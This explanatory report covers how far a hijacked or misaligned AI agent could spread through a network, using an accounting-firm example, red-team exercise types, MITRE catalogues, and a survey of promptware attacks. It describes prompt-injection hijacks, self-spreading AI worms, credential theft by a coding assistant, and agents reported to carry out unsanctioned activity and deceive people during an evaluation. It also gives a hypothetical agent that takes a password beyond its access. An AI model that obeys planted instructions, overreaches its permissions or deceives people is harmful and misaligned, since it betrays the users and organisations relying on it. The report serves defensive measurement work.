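# Measuring how far a hijacked AI agent could spread through a network

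## Lateral movement, adversary emulation and hijacked agents

Lateral movement is the part of a computer intrusion in which an attacker goes from the first compromised system to others in the same network or a connected one. Organisations measure their exposure to it by having people imitate intruders under agreed rules and recording how far they get. Lateral movement can now also start from an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer), a browser, an email account or a database. The agent holds accounts and keys on these networks to do its work. An outsider who takes over the agent can use them, and an agent that pursues a goal its operators never intended already has them.

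### One laptop in an office

Suppose a bookkeeper at an accounting firm with forty employees opens a malicious attachment, and an intruder gains control of the bookkeeper's laptop. The laptop is the intruder's foothold, meaning the first system or account an intruder controls. It may hold little of value, but the bookkeeper has email, a shared drive and the payroll application open, and the intruder can now use all of them under the bookkeeper's name. The shared drive contains a note from the firm's technician with the password to the backup server. That server holds copies of every other machine, including the one that manages everybody's accounts. After the attachment, the intruder can reach these copies with the bookkeeper's access and the password in the note, without breaking any software.

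MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that covers such steps under the heading *Lateral Movement*. In this entry, an intruder explores the network to find a target, then passes through several systems and accounts to reach it. One of the nine techniques listed exploits software flaws on other machines, but several need no flaw. An intruder can log in to a remote service with a valid account, send deceptive email from a colleague's mailbox, leave a tainted file in a shared folder, or present a stolen access token, the digital pass that programs use in place of a password. MITRE adds that intruders who combine legitimate credentials with the network's own administrative tools may be harder to spot than those who install their own tools.

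An intruder's reach, which practitioners also call the "blast radius", is the set of systems, accounts and data the intruder gained access to. At the accounting firm, it grew from one laptop to nearly everything. It can extend well beyond one building. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) described a test in which its own team gained a lasting presence in the network of a large critical infrastructure organisation and moved across several geographically separate sites, even though the organisation had a mature security programme.

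### Four kinds of authorised attack

A red team attacks an organisation with its permission, and a blue team defends it. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes security standards, advises organisations to write down the scope of such testing in advance, along with limits such as acceptable hours and excluded attack types. The exercises differ in where they begin and what they deliver.

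| Exercise | Starts from | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | A network or application to attack, from outside or inside | Weaknesses the testers could exploit, and the data or business processes behind them |
| Red team exercise | An objective, such as reaching the payroll data unnoticed | Whether the team got there, and whether the defenders noticed |
| Adversary emulation | Knowledge of how a particular kind of attacker behaves | Which of that attacker's known actions the defenders detected or stopped |
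| Assumed breach | A foothold that the organisation grants | What the testers reached from there, and whether anyone detected them |

A vulnerability scan, as CIS explains, automatically checks for known weaknesses and stops there. Penetration testing, which people often confuse with scanning, goes on to exploit the weaknesses to see how far an attacker could get. At the accounting firm, a scan would flag an out-of-date mail server, while a penetration tester would break in through that server and take the payroll file.

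The other names are less settled. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) reserves "adversary emulation" for exercises that draw on intelligence about specific adversaries. It uses "red teaming" for exercises that pursue an objective without such intelligence while avoiding detection. CIS, however, uses "red team" for the imitation of a specific attacker or category of attacker, which MITRE calls emulation. European usage matches that of CIS. The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* presents a framework for "ethical red-teaming" in which each test mimics real attackers, using intelligence prepared for the organisation concerned. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines "red team exercise" broadly enough to cover both meanings, since it requires only a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes.

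MITRE's usage is the most helpful of these because it separates testing whether a company can detect one known group from testing whether it can withstand whatever a clever team thinks up. Still, anyone reading a test report has to check what the testers started with and what they counted, whatever the test is called.

Real exercises also mix the types. In 2023 CISA ran an assessment called SILENTSHIELD that lasted about eight months, including three spent working with the target organisation's staff. The team first emulated a sophisticated state attacker, aiming to take over the organisation's domain (the central directory that controls who can log in to what) and find paths to other networks. After meeting its first objectives, it switched to the tools and habits of a wider and often less skilled set of attackers to draw the defenders' attention. It left the system logs intact so that the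 defenders could trace the whole breach.

The available reports on an attacker limit how accurate an emulation can be. For MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans*, staff turned public reports on the hacking group APT3 into a sequence of actions that a test team could follow. They found plenty of reporting on malware and first compromises but not much on how attackers chain techniques together or what they do at the keyboard, so they relied on general red-team experience for the rest. Lateral movement is part of what was missing, so even a careful emulation of a well-known group is partly guesswork at the stage where the attacker spreads through the network.

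*Assumed Breach*, an explanation by the security vendor Evolve Security, describes a test in which the tester starts with an authorised foothold inside the network. The aim is to find out what an attacker who is already inside can do and whether anyone would detect it. No official definition of assumed breach is as widely used as NIST's definition of red teaming.

Two CISA tests from 2026 show why lateral movement should be tested separately from the initial break-in. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), three employees at a water and wastewater organisation clicked on the red team's links, and security staff isolated their workstations after about ten, two and twenty minutes. The break-in had failed. CISA then had the organisation's own IT staff run the red team's software on a chosen internal machine. From there the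 team took over the domain and reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources.

CISA tested a government-services organisation at the same time, with methods that WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) describes as nearly identical. Alerts went off there too, but staff did not respond effectively. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, writes that this organisation learned of the breach only when CISA reported it. The two organisations differed enormously in time to detection, the time between an intruder's first action and a defender noticing it, yet CISA compromised both domains. The water organisation's fast response therefore gave no assurance that the accounts and permissions further into its network were secure.

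An assumed-breach test grants the attacker a foothold, so its result holds only if somebody gets in, and it does not measure how likely that is. In all four exercises, a mistake on a working network can do real damage. Testers who cannot accept that risk use a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises.

### The ATT&CK catalogue

MITRE's catalogue, ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge), grew out of exercises that assumed a breach had already happened. In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment on a working part of its own corporate network. One team periodically emulated known attackers there, and another hunted for them in the monitoring data. Strom and colleagues recount that both teams came to depend on a common list of what attackers do after getting in. The emulation team wrote its scenarios from the list, and the defenders measured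 their progress against it. MITRE created the first version in September 2013 and released it publicly in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its main section, which covers company networks.

A tactic is a short-term goal during an attack, and a technique is a means of achieving it. Lateral movement is a tactic, and one of its techniques is using a valid account to log in to a service that accepts remote connections. Doing so through Secure Shell, a standard way to connect to Linux and Mac machines, is a sub-technique. A procedure is what a particular attacker did on a particular occasion. These levels let two teams with different tools compare results, because both can report which techniques they used and which ones the defenders saw.

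Strom and colleagues warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. Many of the listed actions are also ordinary work. People log in to valid accounts all day, so the use of an account would rarely justify an alert without further context. An AI agent does nearly everything through valid accounts, so the same problem applies to most of what a defender would see it do. The catalogue records behaviour that attackers have already shown, and its coverage of AI is still growing. The October 2026 release added techniques that focus on AI or rely on it, and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

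### How an agent becomes a foothold

Suppose the accounting firm gives the bookkeeper an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads incoming mail, opens attachments, looks up suppliers in a database, prepares payments and files the documents on the shared drive. So that it can do this without someone entering passwords, the firm issues it delegated credentials, which are the keys, tokens and accounts an agent holds to act for someone. Before any attack, the agent can therefore already use the mailbox and shared drive that the intruder on the laptop had to gain access to.

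eWeek draws the connection to agents in its account of the CISA tests. Controls on identities and permissions matter more, it argues, as companies bring in agents that can rely on delegated permissions, on keys for connecting programs, or on service accounts, which belong to software instead of people. Neither of the two organisations used a Microsoft feature that can restrict such software accounts by location or risk. This is an observation about where the weak points lie. CISA's team did not attack through an agent.

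In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to the way developers build agents. The model generally receives the developer's instructions and the material it is working on, such as an invoice, as one combined input with no firm boundary between them. An attacker can therefore send what looks like an ordinary invoice but contains text meant for the agent. An agent that carries out the attacker's instructions is called a hijacked agent. CAISI regards agent hijacking as the latest form of an old problem in computer security, the failure to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted data.

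Hijacking an agent doesn't require malware. The agent is still the same program working from the same accounts, and only the source of its instructions has changed. An attacker might use only the agent's own tools. In one CAISI scenario, the planted text told the agent to write a personal email to everyone the user was meeting, with a link that an attacker could control. When the recipients are colleagues, ATT&CK calls this internal spearphishing and lists it under lateral movement. In another scenario, the agent was told to download and run a program from an untrusted address. That program could be malware, which would let the attacker continue with a conventional intrusion from the user's machine. CAISI's testers frequently got the agent to comply in both kinds of scenario.

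The attacker does not need a stolen account either. Zenity Labs, a security research group, describes a case study in MITRE ATLAS, a companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In it, an outsider takes control of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and uses it as a malicious insider when an employee asks for a supplier's bank details.

Researchers usually report the results of hijacking tests as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. That goal is often a single action, such as sending an email or running a file. A high rate is therefore good evidence that an agent can serve as a foothold, but weak evidence about how far an attack could spread from there.

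### Three starting points

An AI system can attack a network without being hijacked. A misaligned agent pursues a goal its operators did not intend, with no outsider directing it. At the accounting firm, for example, an agent told to clear the invoice backlog might find its own account too limited and take the technician's password. A user, whether a criminal or an authorised tester, can also openly tell a model to attack.

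Much of the available evidence concerns models that were openly instructed to attack. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned over malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Between them, the accounts had used AI for all 14 ATT&CK tactics in the analysis, from reconnaissance to impact. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to map to these tactics, so the study covers well-documented misuse rather than all misuse. It is useful evidence about what attackers want from a model, but it has almost no bearing on how easily a stranger could hijack the bookkeeper's agent, because the account holders were the users and had no need to hijack anything.

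As a hypothetical example, suppose a model instructed to attack crosses a simulated office network in half of its runs. A hijacked agent can do the same damage only if the hijack first succeeds. If one planted message in ten works, and the agent then performs as well as the instructed model, the chance per message is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. But the assumption of equal performance is shaky. The agent could do worse, because the instructed model may have attack tools and a full briefing, while the agent has software for handling invoices, a few lines of planted text, and perhaps safety training that makes it stop halfway. It could also do better, because it starts with working accounts on a real network, which the instructed model may have to obtain for itself. The 50 per cent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often the agent would cross the network once hijacked.

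With a misaligned agent, the unknown is how often a model would attack without being told to, and a test that orders it to attack can't measure this. Testers can script a misaligned agent's actions and measure how far it would get, much as in an assumed breach, but they can't learn from the script how often a real agent would begin such an attack. To find out, they have to watch agents that nobody has told to misbehave. Emulation in MITRE's sense is also awkward here, because it depends on a record of how a specific adversary operates, and a newly deployed model may have none.

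Defences carry over just as unevenly. A filter for planted text only helps when there is planted text to catch. A model that reliably refuses criminal requests may still act on a malicious invoice that looks legitimate. Permissions carry over best, because an account that can open the backup server can do so regardless of who or what caused the agent to use it. Assumed-breach findings about accounts therefore transfer better than findings about how a particular model behaves.

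One intrusion can also combine these starting points. An attacker might hijack an agent to gain control of a machine, then set a second model to work from that machine under open instructions. In any real intrusion, including the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, investigators must establish where the instructions came from at each step before they can tell which test results apply.

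## What an emulation exercise would measure

An exercise that starts from an agent would go through the same stages as one that starts from the bookkeeper's laptop. The organisation and the testers agree the scope and rules, and choose an adversary to imitate and the access it begins with. The testers then attack, someone records what the defenders notice, and the testers write a report. Starting from an agent changes the work at every stage, and published guidance covers some stages much better than others.

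The closest thing to a manual is the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang, 2025), produced jointly by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the AI Exchange of OWASP, a software security non-profit. Its chapter on an agent's blast radius has testers simulate the compromise of a single agent and follow the effects through the agents and systems connected to it. The guide is for experienced testers and covers only how to find weaknesses, leaving risk ranking and repairs to other documents. It refers readers to a separate OWASP guide for tests of a model on its own.

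### Scope and rules

Human testers answer to an employer if they break the rules of an exercise, but an agent may break them in the course of its task, so written rules need technical barriers to back them up. Stratfor's *Cyber* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out unsanctioned activity and tried to deceive real people in organisations.

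In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published advice on such barriers in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "Super Intelligence", the government's current term for AI. It contains ten voluntary practices, from technical controls before a test to public reporting after an incident. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test models. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, rather than businesses such as accounting firms.

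The practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. This includes misaligned agents but excludes a hijacked agent, because an adversary directs it. An organisation rehearsing a hijack can still use the advice on containment and evidence, but it has to decide for itself which of the agent's actions should stop the test.

An agent may also have access to systems that its organisation has no right to attack. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent submits payments through a bank's online service. The agent's credentials work on both the firm's shared drive and the bank's service, but the firm can authorise an attack only on the drive. The testers should not attack the bank, so their figure for the agent's reach will be too low, and they can't tell by how much.

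### The adversary and the starting access

*Graph-Based Structural Evaluation of LLM-Translated Adversary Emulation Procedures* (Elmisery, 2026) explains that an adversary emulation plan gives the ATT&CK techniques, the privileges required and the traces that defenders could observe. A plan that starts from an agent also has to cover how the attacker takes control of it, and testers can use MITRE's ATLAS catalogue for that part.

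Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with 16 companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS, as part of an expansion that covers agents. A new filter separates mature threats from emerging ones, which helps anyone who wants to base an exercise on what attackers already do. The project also worked on playbooks for emulating attacks, and its first scenarios included prompt injection of an organisation's chatbot. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its software for automating emulation. The chatbot scenario covers only the hijack, so testers would still have to plan how the attack spreads afterwards.

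MITRE (2026) mapped threats involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without continuous human oversight, to ATLAS techniques and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Testers can use these chokepoints to choose an exercise's steps when they have no full record of one group attacking agents. The emulated adversary is then a composite, so testers can infer little about any particular group from its success.

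So far NIST has mostly supplied terminology. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on securing agents, in a notice that mentions both agent hijacking and misaligned objectives (Federal Register, 2026). In November it published a draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by when in a system's life they occur. A tester can use these categories to specify an attacker who can send the firm invoices but can't read the agent's instructions. The draft also has a new index of attacks on agents. NIST (2026) intends the draft to inform later guides on assessing security and is taking comments until 18 December. NIST also planned to release draft security guidance on agents in late summer or early autumn, and final versions by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer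 release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

Testers need to think more carefully about the starting access than in an ordinary assumed-breach test. They could plant text in an invoice and wait for the agent to act on it, but if the agent ignores the text, the run ends without measuring spread. They could skip the hijack and give the agent the attacker's instructions directly, which measures what this model would do with this access. Or they could leave the model out and use its credentials themselves. Huang includes that last approach and advises repeating tests with agents of different privilege levels. Using the credentials directly shows most clearly what the permissions allow, but not whether the agent would have refused the instructions or lost track of the task halfway.

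The testers should run the exercise from the agent's own account. MITRE notes in the ATLAS entry on lateral movement that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. A test from an ordinary employee's login could therefore make the agent look safer than it is.

### Execution, detection and the report

A human exercise can take months, as SILENTSHIELD did, and nobody expects the team to repeat it. But a test of an agent needs repeated runs because, as Huang warns, an agent's actions can vary even when its inputs are identical. The agent might give up the first time it is denied access in one run, and find the technician's note in the next.

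MITRE's *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for judging the risk that a language model poses when someone uses it in offensive cyber operations. The testers openly instruct the models to attack, with no hijack. In one of the project's tests, presented in *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024), a model had to move from one machine to another in a simulated network without guidance. The simulator offers more than 60 actions based on real tools. The team ran each model 15 times and scored it by the number of actions it took.

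That simulator tracks every event, so the researchers can reconstruct a run exactly. On a working network, the testers have to combine their own notes with whatever the organisation's systems logged. Huang advises checking whether an alert appears at each stage of the spread, and whether staff can match logs from several agents to find where the compromise began. The second check is hard because the shared drive's log would record the invoice agent opening the technician's note, under the agent's own name and during working hours, but not the line of text in an invoice that caused this. To trace the hijack, a defender also needs a record of what the agent read, and the testers should find out beforehand whether the firm keeps one.

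Because the agent might also interfere with its own monitoring, the federal practices include validating and securing the monitors. They also call for operators to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. After an exercise run by people, the team removes its tools and the organisation changes its passwords, but an agent with a memory may retain planted text after these steps. Huang has testers check whether malicious context persists across sessions and, in a separate test, reactivate compromised agents to see how they behave.

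A report on the exercise has to describe the agent in as much detail as the network, because a different model, an extra tool or reworded instructions could change the result even if the network stayed the same. Huang's chapter on blast radius sets no numerical measures, so two teams could follow it and produce findings that can't be compared.

### The measures

Researchers and testers use several measures, often under slightly different names. In the table, a run is one attempt, which begins with the starting access and ends when the attacker reaches the goal, gives up or hits a limit.

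| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attempts that achieve the stated goal, as a share of all attempts | Anything beyond the goal, and how close the failures came |
| Steps completed | Stages passed on a route that the testers laid out in advance | Progress by other routes, and differences in difficulty between steps |
| Completion rate | Runs that pass every step, as a share of all runs | Partial progress, which can be serious in itself |
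| Machines and accounts reached | Separate systems and identities the attacker could use | How much each one matters |
| Privilege gained | The highest level of control, such as administrator of the domain | Damage possible with ordinary access |
| Time taken | Minutes or hours from the first action to the goal | Runs that never get there |
| Cost | Spending on model use, equipment and staff | Failed runs, if the figure covers successes only |
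| Number of actions | Commands and tool calls in a run | What each action did, and how noticeable it was |
| Time to detection | Time from the first action to a defender noticing | Whether anyone then stopped the attack |

The first three measures are easy to confuse. Suppose two models each complete an average of five steps out of ten. One always stops after step five, while the other finishes all ten steps in half its runs and completes no steps in the rest. Their completion rates are 0 and 50 per cent, and a defender should worry much more about the model that sometimes finishes. For this reason, reports on cyber ranges often give both the average number of steps and the completion rate.

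Scores on separate tasks can also overstate a model's ability. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* criticises existing benchmarks for testing tasks in isolation and so missing how the steps of a real campaign depend on each other. A model that succeeds at each of five independent tasks 90 per cent of the time will complete all five in about 59 per cent of runs (0.9⁵). The steps in a real network affect each other, so this figure is a rough guide. Tests of knowledge are even less direct measures of spread. Kouremetis and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered over 90 per cent of the questions in their multiple-choice tests on offensive operations. This result shows that the model knew what an attacker should do next, but the tests did not require it to log in to any machine.

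The number of machines reached depends on what counts as "reached". Forty laptops might answer a signal from the agent's machine, while only three would accept its login and only one would let it install software, so a tester could accurately report 40, 3 or 1. The first section defined reach as requiring access, which rules out the 40. Accounts need a separate count, since a single administrator's account may open every machine in the building. Some of what an agent reaches, such as an online payroll service, isn't a machine in the firm's network. The ATLAS entry lists other destinations that an ordinary count could miss, including vector databases (stores that AI systems search for related text), model registries and training pipelines.

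Privilege gained can understate the danger of a hijacked agent. An intruder on a laptop often has to become an administrator before doing serious harm, but the invoice agent can already prepare payments. An attacker could use it to redirect a payment without gaining any privilege, and would score zero on this measure.

Time, cost and number of actions all measure effort, but they mislead when testers handle unsuccessful runs carelessly. OCCULT treats fewer actions as better, which makes sense only among successful runs, because an agent that gives up after three actions would otherwise look the most efficient. Similarly, the cost of a single run can understate the cost of a success. If a run costs $20 and one in five succeeds, an attacker should expect to spend $100 per success, assuming the runs are independent.

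Average time to detection looks too short when testers leave out the attacks that nobody noticed. Suppose defenders detect two of four eight-hour runs, one after 10 minutes and one after 20, and never detect the other two. The average for the detected runs is 15 minutes, even though the defenders missed half the attacks. It is more honest to report that they detected half the runs within 20 minutes and had not detected the others after eight hours.

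Time to detection also depends on when the clock starts. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a defensive system that raises an alert when one machine makes 25 logins within ten seconds. In 50 trials it did so within 2.5 seconds. The median time for the whole cycle, from detection through investigation to a person's approval of the response, was 6.3 seconds. These are good processing times, although 6.3 seconds leaves a person very little time to consider whether to disconnect a server. They are not times to detection as this report uses the term, because that clock starts at the intruder's first action, which may come days before any burst of logins.

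An attack can continue after defenders detect it, so testers need to separately record the time until containment, when the attacker can no longer use what it has gained. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA has issued defensive guidance as AI-driven attacks become more widespread. For a fast-moving agent, the most useful figure may be the number of machines it reached before containment, because that number depends on both the agent's speed and the defenders'.

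### Three runs at the accounting firm

Suppose the accounting firm's testers give the invoice agent an attacker's instructions and let it run three times, restoring the network after each run. It reaches 2 machines, then 2, then 14. The mean is (2 + 2 + 14) ÷ 3 = 6, the median is 2 and the maximum is 14.

The mean is useful for estimating totals. If the firm expected ten such intrusions and every machine cost the same to clean, it should budget for about 60 machines. The mean describes any single intrusion poorly, since no run came near 6. The median describes a typical run. It would stay at 2 even if the third run had reached all 40 laptops, so it is the wrong figure for anyone worried about a disaster. The maximum shows whether the agent can spread widely at all, and here it can. It is not an upper limit on the damage, because a fourth run might go further.

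An attacker who can try repeatedly cares most about how often the agent spreads widely, which it did in one of the three runs. If that were the true rate and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one wide spread in five attempts would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent. But three runs are too few to establish the rate. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for one success in three extends from below 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. The firm could also easily have missed the problem. If the true rate were one in ten, the chance of seeing no wide spread in three runs would be 73 per cent.

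The testers also have to say whether they counted the machine the agent started on. Leaving it out changes the results to 1, 1 and 13 and the mean to 5. They should name the machines too, because if the second machine in both short runs was the backup server, those runs were about as bad as the long one.

### Permitted and observed reach

The firm can work out part of the answer before anyone runs a test. It draws a directed graph in which every account and machine is a point, with an arrow from one point to another wherever control of the first allows a login to the second. The invoice agent's permitted reach is every point someone can get to from the agent's account by following arrows. The observed reach of a run is the set of points the attacker actually got to.

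BloodHound, a program used by both attackers and defenders, draws such graphs for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on company networks. It comes with ready-made queries, such as one that lists the groups of high-value targets. In one OCCULT test, a language model answers 12 of these queries from the same data without using BloodHound. Kouremetis and colleagues then count how many points its answer shares with BloodHound's, which they treat as correct. Nguyen and Vu tried having a model write the queries from plain English. Extra training raised its share of correct answers from 34 to 42 per cent on ten tasks across five synthetic networks. For now, a firm that wants to know its permitted reach should therefore use queries written by experts rather than by a model like the one they trained.

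A graph can also show the logins people have made rather than those they could make. Vallabhaneni and colleagues use records of about 1.65 billion events at Los Alamos National Laboratory, covering 12,425 users and 17,684 machines over 58 days. Their model begins after the first breach and assumes that the intruder mostly abuses valid accounts, much as a hijacked agent would. A login graph is good for spotting a connection that nobody has made before, but it leaves out permissions that nobody used during those 58 days, which an intruder could still use.

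Observed reach can be smaller or larger than permitted reach. Suppose the firm's permission graph puts 25 machines within the agent's reach, and the three runs together reached 14 of them. The firm can't determine from the runs whether the other 11 are protected by something the graph leaves out, such as a firewall, or whether the agent failed to find a route to them. If the agent missed a route, a more capable model could reach those machines next year without any change to the network. This is a good reason to remove unneeded permissions based on the graph alone.

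A run can also go beyond what the graph allows. The technician's note gives the agent a password for the backup server, but the graph shows only official permissions, so it has no arrow from the note to the server. It omits software flaws for the same reason. Permitted reach is therefore not a strict upper limit, and the firm needs to know about any route that lets a run exceed it.

Agents add their own connections. If the invoice agent can ask a second agent to change a supplier's bank details, it can act through that agent's account without logging in to it. Huang has testers examine this kind of trust between agents. A graph drawn only from the central directory would omit the connection, so the testers would have to add it by hand.

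## Threat models and catalogues of reported attacks

A permission graph shows which routes an attacker could take through one firm's network, while reports of past attacks show which kinds of route have worked at least once on a real product. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 attacks on applications that use language models and records how far each one got.

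"Promptware" is a name for planted instructions that act as malware. A kill chain is a list of the stages an attack goes through to reach its goal. The defence company Lockheed Martin published a well-known kill chain for network intrusions in 2011. Defenders find such lists useful because blocking a stage that the attacker needs prevents the later stages.

### The seven stages

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, listed five stages. A revision dated 10 February added two more, reconnaissance and command and control. The table applies all seven stages to the accounting firm's invoice agent.

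| Stage | What happens | At the accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The agent reads planted instructions | An outsider emails an invoice that contains them |
| Privilege escalation | The instructions get the model to do things it would normally refuse | The agent ignores a rule about unusual payments |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals what tools, data and services it can use | The agent lists its accounts, including the shared drive |
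| Persistence | The instructions stay in the agent's memory or in material it will read again | The invoice stays in the mailbox until the agent reviews the month's post |
| Command and control | The agent fetches new instructions from the attacker | The attacker switches the target from payments to payroll |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users, devices or systems | A colleague's agent reads a tainted file on the shared drive |
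| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they came for | The agent changes a supplier's bank details |

The promptware model uses "privilege escalation" to mean jailbreaking, or getting a model past its safety training, whereas ATT&CK uses it to mean gaining higher permissions, such as an administrator's. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay with the same title as the paper, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) compare jailbreaking to an ordinary user becoming an administrator. The comparison is loose, because jailbreaking an invoice agent doesn't give it any new accounts. An attack can therefore pass this stage and still score zero for privilege gained.

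Promptware also performs reconnaissance later than conventional attackers do, since they typically study the target before breaking in. It relies on the hijacked model to identify what the model is connected to.

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which breaks planted instructions into their components, uses the kill chain as an operational view of an attack and notes that attackers may skip stages. The number of stages is therefore a poor measure of harm. For example, an agent that reads a tainted invoice and immediately pays the attacker has caused harm in very few stages.

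Brodt and colleagues say the possible harm depends on the application's tools, the permissions those tools have, and how much the application does without asking a person. An invoice agent is more dangerous if it can send payments as well as prepare them, and even more dangerous if nobody has to confirm them.

Schneier and colleagues argue that developers can't fix prompt injection in current language models, so defenders should assume attackers will gain initial access and try to stop the later stages. This is the reasoning behind an assumed-breach test. Defences against the later stages are less developed. Brodt and colleagues surveyed mitigations and found only three kinds that address lateral movement. Two of them limit what an agent can use on its own device. The third checks for output that copies the agent's input, which could slow spread to other devices, but only after the first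 infection.

### From one victim to many

The model's account of lateral movement covers spread between agents in one application, between applications on one device, and between users or devices.

An agent with broad permissions is enough for an attack to spread between applications on one device. In one demonstration, researchers planted text in a Google Calendar invitation. After the victim asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and streamed video of the victim.

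An attack can spread between users through the messages an agent sends. In the laboratory study *Here Comes the AI Worm*, text planted in an email made an email assistant copy that text into new messages, which other people's assistants then read. An attack can also move through a company's existing data flows. In the AgentFlayer attack, researchers submitted a customer support ticket that the company's software automatically passed to an internal tracker. When a developer asked a coding assistant to summarise the open tickets, the assistant could find credentials on the developer's machine and send them out.

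This definition of lateral movement is wider than the one in the first section, where an intruder moves from one compromised system to another. Google's assistant already had permission to open Zoom, so the researchers gained no new machine or account when it did. By the same reasoning, an invoice agent that reads a malicious email and alters a file on the shared drive might count as lateral movement, even though it used only the access the firm had given it. The paper's figures for lateral movement therefore can't be compared with those from ordinary network intrusions.

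In the January version, Brodt and colleagues claim that self-copying instructions change the ratio of successful injections to hijacked agents from "1:1 to 1:n". An attacker who would otherwise have to succeed fifty times to hijack fifty agents can then hijack many with one success. The claim correctly describes what can happen, but it doesn't specify how large n is.

Suppose the hijacked invoice agent sends the planted text to 20 contacts, 10 of whom have an agent that reads their mail, and the text works on 5 per cent of those agents. Each hijacked agent then hijacks 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 others on average. The expected total, including the first agent, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If the text works on 20 per cent of the agents, each one hijacks two others on average, and the number of new hijackings doubles each round until the attack starts running out of new agents. The success rate can therefore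 determine whether the firm has a small incident or an epidemic. The spread also depends on whether the recipients' agents read the message and whether they can send mail without approval.

The worm study gives a reason not to assume the worse case, because Schneier and colleagues describe the worm's spread as sublinear, meaning it grew more slowly than a straight line.

### The 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues describe their cases as prominent studies and real-world incidents that affected products in use. They reviewed published material and ran no experiments. The table gives their counts by period.

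| Period | Attacks | With persistence | With lateral movement | With four or more stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025–2026 | 21 | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 18 | 11 | 22 |

Twenty-one of the attacks are from 2025 and 2026. The paper's abstract also counts "at least twenty-one" attacks with four or more stages, but that is a different set, which includes cases from 2024, and the paper's breakdown by period gives 22 for it. The last period runs only to the start of 2026, so it covers little more than a year.

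Lateral movement appeared in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 (25 per cent) and eight of the 21 from 2025–2026 (38 per cent). Brodt and colleagues conclude that persistence and lateral movement have become standard components of promptware campaigns. This overstates how common lateral movement is, since 13 of the 21 latest attacks did not include it. The increase is also weak evidence of a trend. If the 11 cases with lateral movement had been distributed at random among the 33 attacks since the start of 2024, three or fewer would have fallen in 2024 about 36 per cent of the time.

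The rise in absolute numbers, from three cases to eight, is easier to accept, and a change in targets is a plausible reason for it. Early targets were mostly chatbots, which gave an attack few places to spread. Later ones included assistants with control over a phone and coding tools that can run programs. But researchers were also paying more attention to these products, and the counts don't show how much of the rise came from each cause.

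No attack in the collection completed more than five of the seven stages. Only two kept control through the model, by having it fetch new instructions. In several others, the attacker used the agent to start a program and then relied on conventional malware. A defender who monitors only the agent would lose track of those attacks once the malware took over.

Most of the paper's worked examples, including the calendar, email and ticket attacks, are demonstrations by researchers. They show that a product was vulnerable, but they involved no criminal and usually no victim. The paper also discusses a real theft from early 2025, in which someone got into the control panel of AiXBT, a cryptocurrency trading agent, and queued commands that made it transfer about $105,000. This was closer to breaking into an account than to planting text in something the agent reads, and the thief didn't need the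 attack to spread any further. In another case, from late 2023, a customer persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a vehicle for one dollar, but nobody suffered a loss.

### One agent enlists another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as a ticket for a new laptop. Its Now Assist platform adds AI agents that can find one another and divide a task among themselves. AppOmni, a security company, first disclosed a weakness in this arrangement, and The Hacker News (2025) reported it in November.

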